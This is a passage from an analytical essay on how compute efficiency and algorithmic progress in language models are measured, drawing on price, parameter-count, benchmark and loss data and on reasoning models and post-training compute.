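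These two models divide their compute very differently between parameters and training tokens. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the newer model uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters on each token, while GPT-3 used all 175 billion. By the standard formula, matching GPT-3's compute with so few active parameters takes about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 50 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. The comparison also relies on a single benchmark, and preparation for the test explains much of the apparent progress on that benchmark in other comparisons. It is good evidence that efficiency has improved severalfold a year over a long period, but weak evidence for any exact rate.

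### Catching up and advancing the frontier

All these comparisons start from a capability that some model already has. Scher calls the fall in the compute needed to reproduce it "catch-up" progress. Frontier progress, by contrast, is the increase in the best models' capability that comes from better methods rather than extra compute.

Frontier progress is harder to measure because the model needed for the comparison was never built. To find how much of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 came from better methods, researchers would ideally train a model with GPT-4's recipe and GPT-5's compute. The Rosetta Stone paper's main method uses the slope within model families as a substitute for that experiment.

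Catching up can be faster for several reasons. Followers can train on the outputs of the stronger model (distillation). They know the goal is achievable and often have a rough idea of how the leader reached it. They may also care more about cost, whereas a company trying to set a record may accept a wasteful training run to get there first.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds a similar division in its data. Better methods matter most below the frontier, where they let small, cheap models do what only much larger ones could do before, while access to compute matters more at the frontier. There are exceptions, such as GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

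Catch-up may not always be faster. If returns to compute diminish sharply at the frontier, even a small improvement in capability there could count as a very large efficiency gain.

The catch-up rate is the one that matters for rules based on training compute. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. If a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute today, it would need 10²⁴ FLOP after a little over four years at 3× a year, but after less than 14 months at 60×.

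### Estimates from prices

Many developers don't disclose training compute, but nearly all of them publish prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price, then fitted this formula:

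log(price) = constant + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), straightens the S-shaped curve of benchmark scores. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price over time for models with the same score. The main analysis leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

To estimate software progress from prices, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition should keep profit margins low. They also divided out hardware improvement, which they estimated cuts costs by 30% a year. The ranges below are 90% intervals.

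| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, all models | Open-weight models, after hardware adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME (competition math) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32) | Too few models |

The two adjusted figures agree closely, but they depend on leaving out the poor-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond was 0.85×, with an interval from 0.4× to 1.7×, which is consistent with no progress. The rate also varies with the score: prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band on GPQA Diamond, compared with 1.7-fold for those in the lowest.

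Earlier research found that the price per token fell much faster, by 10 to 1,000 times a year. Part of the difference arises because reasoning models write far more tokens per question, which pricing the whole benchmark takes into account. The cost of running the best available model rose by 3 to 18 times a year over the same period, even as existing capabilities became cheaper.

The more basic limitation is that prices reflect the cost of running a model, which a developer can lower by training a smaller model for longer. Such a model would count as progress in this study even if it took more training compute than the model it replaced.

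Price isn't a precise guide to inference compute either. Scher estimated that running the Artificial Analysis tests cost about $38 with Qwen3-30B-A3B and $3.40 with Qwen2.5-72B. But Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it needed roughly a third as many operations as Qwen2.5-72B, even with seven times as many tokens.

The adjusted rate of about 3× a year therefore doesn't confirm the 3× that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining, because it describes running models rather than training them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the GPQA Diamond figure for a question about running models, namely how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. Tadepalli still considers the evidence too thin to use alone, because it covers few open models over a short period. Pooling it with three estimates based on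 training gives a central rate of about 2.5× a year.

### Estimates from parameter counts

Another approach tracks how many parameters a model needs to reach a given score. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's "capability density" like this:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, would need to get the same score. The researchers estimated it by running the two-step forecasting method backward, from score to loss to parameter count.

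Across 29 open base models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Sun Maosong's team at Tsinghua University, which proposed the "Densing Law", gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for the period up to April 2025. At these rates, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of 11 to 12 a year.

This resembles the matched-score estimates, but the method doesn't hold training compute fixed. A developer who halves the parameters and doubles the tokens uses the same amount of training compute. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase in density to more and better data. Meta trained the first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, almost 11 times as many. A Llama 3 model with a tenth of the parameters of an original Llama model would therefore have taken slightly more compute to train, so its density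 could be ten times higher with no gain in training efficiency.

The trend doesn't hold for every kind of ability either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 100 open-weight models on obscure facts that a model has to memorize because it can't work them out, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. If the densing law applied to this kind of knowledge, accuracy at a given size should have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer small models can match older large ones on reasoning tests while knowing much less, so how fast they appear to catch up depends on how much the chosen benchmark tests recall.

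## Models that score far above or below the compute trend

Statisticians call a model's distance from the compute trend its residual. It can be expressed in points or converted into a compute factor, which is the compute the trend would require for the model's score divided by the compute the model used. Denain found that the trend for GPQA Diamond rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a model 6 points above it has a compute factor of about 3. Where the trend rises only 3 points per tenfold increase, as it might near the ceiling, the same 6 points imply a factor of 100. A large compute factor may therefore reflect a modest score gap on a flat part of the curve.

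### Better data and longer training

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known small models that score above the compute trend. Microsoft trained them largely on heavily filtered web pages and synthetic data, meaning text written by other language models. Epoch AI cites them as an example of how synthetic data can reduce the training compute a model needs, partly because developers can tailor the data to the tasks they care about.

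Filtering alone can help a lot too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on public datasets from different years and found that better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they suspect filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from messier text. If so, this would help explain why many of the models far above the trend are small.

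Training a small model for a long time also makes it look unusually good, but mainly when scores are plotted against parameter count, as with the densing law. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters but took a similar amount of training compute. Training a small model this long isn't the most efficient use of compute, so Llama 3 8B probably matched the larger model because Meta had also improved its data or methods.

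### Leaving out the teacher's compute

Distillation produces some of the largest compute factors. DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train, which looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency.

DistilBERT's real gain is smaller than it appears, partly because it reached only 97% of BERT's score. A version of BERT trained with less compute could also have reached 97%, and it might have needed much less if the curve of score against compute is flat there. More importantly, DistilBERT needed BERT as its teacher. Counting both training runs, DistilBERT took 103% of BERT's compute and scored slightly lower.

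Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. A company that wants a cheaper version of a model it already owns needs to count only the 3%. Someone estimating the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time should count the teacher's too. When one teacher has many students, its compute can be divided among them. If the teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP and each of ten students took 10²³, an equal share raises each student's total to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 11 times the compute of its own training run.

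Generating synthetic data also takes compute. Writing a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as learning from it, so if the student reads every token once, the ratio is:

generation compute / student's training compute = teacher's parameters / (3 × student's parameters)

For example, a teacher model with 70 billion parameters uses 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. A student model with 4 billion parameters uses 2.4 × 10²² FLOP to train on them, about a sixth as much. The usual estimate of the student's training compute includes only the second figure. The combined total is even higher if the developer discards some of the generated text.

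Distillation and synthetic data may not explain all of the rapid progress that researchers have measured. Epoch AI notes that some studies still find very fast progress after trying to exclude models trained this way. Excluding them all is difficult, however, because developers often don't disclose how they made their training data.

### Large models that fall short

BLOOM and OPT 66B both fall well below the trend. BLOOM's largest version has 176 billion parameters and took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which implies about 370 billion training tokens, or two per parameter. OPT 66B took about 7 × 10²² FLOP, which implies just under three tokens per parameter. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the most efficient ratio was around 20 tokens per parameter, so both models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

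Llama 2 7B beat BLOOM on MMLU with 22% of BLOOM's training compute, so BLOOM's compute factor relative to the Llama 2 family is below 0.22.

BLOOM scored 31% on MMLU, while GPT-3, which is almost exactly the same size, scored 44% with even fewer training tokens and less compute. Too few tokens therefore can't fully explain BLOOM's low score. Its multilingual training text is a more likely reason for the gap with GPT-3, since MMLU, like HellaSwag, is in English. BLOOM might be much closer to the trend on a multilingual test.

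### Giving every model the same preparation

A model can also fall below the trend because it has had little practice with the kind of question on the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested how much this matters with 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time developers began to describe practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. They then fitted this formula:

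score = chance score + α × max(0, log(compute) − threshold) + θ × newer

Here "newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' average lead at the same compute. The threshold is the point at which models start to beat chance.

The researchers next fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and tested them all again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 math examples. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned only some copies of the older models, to see whether practice could create a lead like the newer models'. The results, in percentage points, were:

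| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models before the extra training | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer and older models after the same extra training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without the extra training | 8.6 | 22.3 |

The remaining half-point gaps were not statistically significant. If MMLU scores rose by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 7.3-point lead would look like a fourfold gain in compute efficiency, and a half-point lead would look like a 10% gain.

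Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from the question format. In the standard test, the model picks one of four listed options. The gap between newer and older models shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8 when the model's answer was instead taken to be the one it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models were apparently better at multiple-choice tests than older ones trained with the same compute, but not much more knowledgeable.

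The older models began to score above chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 23 times less. Fine-tuning takes very little compute, so a developer could use it to produce an apparent 23-fold efficiency gain on this measure.

The study is strong evidence that single-benchmark comparisons can greatly exaggerate efficiency gains, but it doesn't show that pretraining stopped improving. Many of the newer models were small and trained for a long time, so even matching older models at the same compute may reflect some real progress. The math result is harder to interpret than the MMLU result because OpenAI's models helped write both of the study's math datasets. The extra training was therefore partly distillation and may have taught the older models some math.

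The choice of practice material also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small math model on four datasets and found that its score on a set of competition problems varied by more than 16 points. As an alternative, they train the model on the benchmark itself with reinforcement learning. The model first practices on a single question with a known answer. It then attempts the other questions without seeing the answers and is rewarded for whichever answer it gives most often.

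Wang and Heckel applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions had originally scored 27 points higher on average, but the gap almost disappeared once every model received the same practice training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, was an exception and kept a consistent lead. That lead seems to reflect a real gain in ability, although the model's compute total still leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model.

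### Compute, shared progress, developer and model

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to separate the reasons for differences in score in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and fitted this formula:

logit(score) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

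The period effect measures progress shared by the whole industry, the developer effect measures a company's usual advantage or disadvantage, and the model effect is what remains. The slope β was 0.79, so each effect is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(effect / 0.79).

Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between individual models accounted for 47%, and developers and shared progress made up the rest. Shared progress increased compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the earliest and latest of three periods. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a group of small developers, and Microsoft used it 60.5 times as efficiently as that group. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after accounting for release period.

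That variation is less surprising because most of the 809 models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has many fine-tuned variants of the same base models. The model effect therefore reflects successful fine-tuning, failed experiments and tuning for the benchmark, as well as differences in pretraining.

The developer factors are also much less stable than a figure like 60.5 suggests. In the full sample, Microsoft is about 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek. The study's separate fits for major developers give Microsoft a 20-fold advantage among models with below-median compute, but only 1.3-fold among those with above-median compute.

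The developer effect also includes gains from teacher models, whose compute the study leaves out. This affects the two developers with the highest factors: Microsoft, which relied heavily on synthetic data, and Nvidia, which distilled some of its small models. In the study's own example of falling compute requirements, Google's Flan-UL2 used about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and scored 16.6% on MMLU-Pro after a correction for guessing, while Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That 50-fold reduction excludes the compute used to train Minitron's teacher model.

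But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and then using distillation to restore its performance. Nvidia had trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the standard formula. Including this compute turns the 50-fold reduction into an almost sixfold increase.

Among the highest-scoring models, the study attributes 80–90% of performance to compute. This result depends partly on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. When the researchers removed the 16 models with outside compute estimates, compute was still the main driver of progress at the frontier, but its exact share is much less certain.

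### Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less, including some that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure covers post-training as well as pretraining.

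Outside estimates had often been higher. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size and training compute of AI models, had guessed that pretraining for the Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov reasoned that a figure four times lower could also fit Anthropic's prices if the models were smaller than expected, were trained on fewer tokens per parameter and ran less efficiently on Anthropic's chips. The prices are therefore weak evidence for any particular estimate of training compute.

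Correcting an overestimate of a model's training compute moves the model left on the plot, which raises it relative to the trend. Lowering an estimate from 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶ FLOP triples the model's compute factor and, at the GPQA Diamond slope, adds about 6 points to its residual. If researchers had used the wrong figure to fit the trend, they would also need to refit the trend.

Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic had contacted a writer to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The company expected future models to be much bigger. A year later, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the unusually capable Claude Mythos Preview, couldn't establish whether a larger training run explained the improvement, because there were no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

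McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. That may be true, but Anthropic can't see its competitors' training data. The emphasis on algorithms seems to conflict with the finding that compute explains most performance at the frontier, but the two claims cover different periods, and the earlier study left out reasoning models.

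Anthropic can use little compute for one training run and still need a lot overall. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 70 million chip-hours at 40% of peak speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $140 million, or less than 2% of the quarter's spending.

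Nesov points out that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, which could exclude the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, and guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the other models, 10²⁶ FLOP is only an upper limit, so researchers can rule out higher estimates but can't calculate how far above the trend any particular Claude model lies.

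## Reasoning models and post-training

Reasoning models weaken the link between training compute and benchmark scores even more than the outliers in the previous section do. Developers teach a pretrained model to write out long reasoning before it answers, which can raise its scores sharply while adding little to its training compute.

A reasoning model usually starts by learning from examples of written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then trains it on large numbers of problems that a program can check, such as math questions with known answers. After many rounds, the model tends to write much more before answering, and often checks its work or tries another approach when one fails.

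Reasoning models score higher partly because post-training has improved their parameters and partly because they spend more inference compute on each question. Pretraining compute, on the horizontal axis, reflects neither change. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimate that early reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from. On GPQA Diamond, where scores rose by about 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute, 20% more should add less than 1 point.

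Pachocki argues that the methods modern AI uses besides pretraining mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. That may be right, but those methods still matter a lot. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open reasoning models whose base models have equal pretraining loss, newer ones score higher.

### The gain from early reasoning models

Ho and Berg asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. They fitted a sigmoid to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to convert o1's score into an equivalent amount of pretraining compute.

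On GPQA Diamond, o1's score at its high setting corresponded to about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a competition math test. They also tried o1-preview, o1 at its medium setting and o3 as the reasoning model. The gains were generally around tenfold. The o3 comparison is the most speculative, because OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.

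They also compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially the older model with reasoning training. This is plausible because Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10 times.

Users can turn Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off, so comparing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also roughly separates the effect of better parameters from that of longer reasoning. Ho and Berg found that reasoning training and extended thinking contributed about equally. Since the two contributions multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each. The separation is imperfect because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet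 even with extended thinking off.

The gains in ECI scores are of similar size. In Epoch AI's data, o1 scores 13.3 points higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 7.5 points higher than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama models gain roughly 9 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the first gap is equivalent to using about 16–30 times as much compute, and the second to using about 5–7 times as much.

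These figures are all imprecise. OpenAI's later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, which probably makes the fitted curve too steep, as in the pooled fits, and so understates the gain from reasoning. Leaked test questions could make the gain look too large. Ho and Berg also couldn't check their result against many other developers, because they had too few data points to fit a curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, and no compute estimates for Gemini.

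### Where reasoning helps less

The gain from reasoning varies between benchmarks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, it was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg also compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection that had suitable pairs. The reasoning models scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of these benchmarks, but essentially no higher on about a tenth of them.

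Reasoning models did little better than non-reasoning models on GeoBench, the photo-location test, or on Lech Mazur's creative writing benchmark. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was only minimally better than GPT-4o at personal writing and text editing. One likely reason is that a program can check a math answer much more easily than it can judge a story, so math gives reinforcement learning a clearer signal. Developers have also put a lot of effort into math.

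This explanation doesn't fit every case. Reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, a test that involves images. Several of them also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for creative open-ended answers, even though GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and had probably used more training compute. Ho and Berg still think it matters how easily answers can be checked, and they warn that benchmarks overrepresent tasks with clear right answers. The average gain on real work may therefore be smaller than the average gain on tests.

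### Estimates from before reasoning models

Earlier post-training methods also produced gains of this size. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues collected results for these methods, mostly from models that are very weak by today's standards. Most of the gains they could estimate were between 5x and 30x, though some were far larger. The table shows several methods besides Toolformer and InstructGPT.

| Method | Compute efficiency gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Inference cost |
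|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26× on SuperGLUE, less on other tests | None | 5–50× |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9× on many tests | None | 10× |
| WebGPT, trained to use a browser | Over 13× on question answering | 0.01% | 1× |
| LATS, an agent program | Over 10× on HumanEval | None | 80× |
| AlphaCode's selection among many programs | About 6× on coding | 0.45% | Under 2× |
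| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10× on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned technical text | About 5× on science and technical tests, over 67× on math | 10% | 1× |

Many of these figures are lower bounds. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they often estimated a gain by finding a larger model that the improved one had beaten, as in the Toolformer comparison.

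Step-by-step prompting is the closest precursor to the reasoning models, and its gain of over 9× is similar to the tenfold gain from o1, but the two were measured from very different baselines. GPT-4o already benefited from years of post-training work, so o1's gain came on top of much of what the table describes. Multiplying the gains may not give their combined effect, because the methods overlap, and Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how much they achieve together. The gain from step-by-step reasoning also tends to be larger in bigger models, so a factor measured on an old model may not apply to a new one.

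### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large non-reasoning model, in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 scores 12.4 points higher on the ECI. At the Llama slope, matching GPT-5 with GPT-4.5's recipe would take 13 to 24 times GPT-4.5's training compute. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

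This broke a long pattern. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation, and continuing to do so would have meant about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Epoch AI explains the change in terms of costs rather than FLOP counts. Until late 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. For a model like GPT-4.5, that might mean $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With that split, tripling post-training raises the total cost by only 2%, whereas tripling pretraining nearly triples it. Epoch AI thinks the two increases were equally useful at the time, which would make post-training a much better use of additional spending.

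Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training achieves the same performance as the original $202 million. The tenfold figure seems to come from the same kind of evidence as Ho and Berg's estimate, so it doesn't independently support their estimate.

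OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it didn't because reinforcement learning takes a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a larger model, and because good training tasks take time to build. OpenAI was also in a hurry, since Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

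The dollar figures allow a rough check on GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI's example uses $200 million for pretraining, but a note to the essay estimates that training GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at $500 million. At $140 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, the rate used above for Anthropic, $200 million and $500 million correspond to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ and 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate that Mertens and colleagues used, 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, is about 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have cost nearly $6 billion at that rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all its research compute in 2024, so this estimate is very hard to believe.

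GPT-5's final training run used less compute, but Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing it, including experiments, was probably higher, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025.

### The prediction for GPT-6

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling it after that would add substantially to total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would use much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of good text or training tasks.

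OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra a year later but has not published its training compute. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Even at the speed of the older H100, that many chips would pass 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The prediction therefore probably came true, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the final run lasted or how many of the chips it used.

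Pretraining has improved. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better methods could explain part of the speedup, so it isn't direct evidence of more compute. Not every lab may have returned to larger runs, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

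### Counting post-training compute

The simplest way to correct the plot is to add post-training compute to the horizontal axis. Calculating that compute requires the model's active parameter count and the number of tokens it generated during reinforcement learning, including failed attempts. Most leading developers do not publish either number.

Even with perfect data, counting post-training compute would explain little of the gain from the first reasoning models. Adding 20% to a model's compute raises it by 0.08 orders of magnitude, while a ninefold gain is equivalent to 0.95, so more than nine-tenths of the gap would remain.

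It makes more sense to give the two kinds of compute separate slopes:

capability = a + b × log₁₀(pretraining compute) + c × log₁₀(post-training compute)

If tripling post-training is at least as useful as tripling pretraining, c is at least as large as b. For a fixed total, the formula gives the highest capability when the share spent on post-training is c / (b + c), which is at least half. A developer spending only 1% on post-training can therefore make large gains with little extra compute. Epoch AI's forecast uses this reasoning, which depends on both slopes staying constant.

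Estimating b and c properly would require models that differ in only one kind of compute, such as copies of one pretrained model given different amounts of reinforcement learning. Developers can run that experiment, but outsiders can run it only on open models. The slope c would also depend on the benchmark. It might be high for competition math and close to zero for the photo-location test.

### Inference compute as a second axis

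Another repair is to plot scores against training compute and inference compute together. One possible formula is:

score = sigmoid(α + β₁ × log₁₀(training compute) + β₂ × log₁₀(inference compute per question))

The ratio β₂ / β₁ converts an increase in inference compute into the equivalent increase in training compute. If it is 0.5, a tenfold increase in inference compute has the same effect as a 3.2-fold increase in training compute, because 10^0.5 is about 3.2.

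Claude 3.7 Sonnet is useful for estimating this rate because its parameters stay the same whichever thinking budget the user chooses. Extended thinking multiplied its output by 10 to 20 and contributed a factor of about 3.2. Some of the older methods also allow a calculation, if the whole gain came from inference:

| Method | Increase in inference compute | Equivalent increase in training compute | Value of a tenfold increase in inference |
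|---|---|---|---|
| Extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10–20× | About 3.2× | 2.4–3.2× |
| LATS on HumanEval | 80× | Over 10× | Over 3.3× |
| Choosing the best of 100 math solutions | 200× | Over 26× | Over 4.1× |
| Step-by-step prompting | 10× | Over 9× | Over 9× |

The rates differ too much for a single β₂ to cover every method. Part of the variation may come from diminishing returns, since a model that answers immediately gains more from its first few hundred tokens of reasoning than from the next few thousand. The Claude figure is also uncertain, because the total gain it is based on could be anywhere from 1 to 100.

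Better data is available for this correction than for the others. Anyone who runs a benchmark can record how many tokens the model writes, and Epoch AI does so. Token counts are enough to compare one model at several thinking budgets, because the parameter count cancels out. Comparing different models also requires their active parameter counts, which developers of closed models keep secret.

Price can serve as a rough guide to how much computation a model performs. Gundlach and colleagues describe their collection of current and historical prices for running benchmarks as the largest to date. Many published results report only a model's score at its best setting, but researchers need scores at several settings to see how much the extra inference compute contributed.

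### Fitting reasoning models separately

Researchers can also keep the same horizontal axis and fit separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. If the axis is release date, this requires only each model's score, its date and whether it is a reasoning model, all of which are available. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared this approach with seven other curves by repeatedly fitting each one to earlier models and predicting later ones. Separate straight lines did best overall across the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of math benchmarks. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other curves also did well on individual measures, so the results don't establish an exact growth rate.

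In Epoch AI's data, the ECI frontier rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, is almost exactly what the 14-point trend predicts for 13 months after GPT-5 scored 150. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, reported after Epoch AI revised the index in November, is about 6 points above the trend. Earlier in the year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's time-horizon trend at a 50% success rate, but well within the margin of error.

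Plotting separate lines against training compute for reasoning and non-reasoning models would be more useful, because the gap between them would show how much more efficiently reasoning models use compute. But this requires compute estimates for reasoning models, and most of the best ones are closed. Estimating their compute from their scores would be circular. Even using scores to identify large training runs is now risky, because reasoning models can reach the same scores with less compute. Epoch AI used this method to find models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, looking for scores at least as high as that of the weakest model known to have passed that threshold.

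According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward, although the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, but they may not be the only one, because the April date is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. One possible reason is that it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Another is that it has only about a year of earlier data, which makes a change harder to detect. The acceleration also differed between companies. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's scores rose by only about 2 points a year from GPT-4 to the August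 2024 version of GPT-4o, then by about 16 a year from o1-preview to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's were already rising by more than 11 points a year from Claude 2 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rose by about 16 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.

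## Estimates of algorithmic progress from published loss figures

ECI scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, because few older models have results on the benchmarks the index combines. Researchers were already reporting loss on standard texts in 2012. Loss is also continuous, and strong models don't bunch up at a maximum score. Most usefully, experiments have established a formula for how loss falls as models get more parameters and data.

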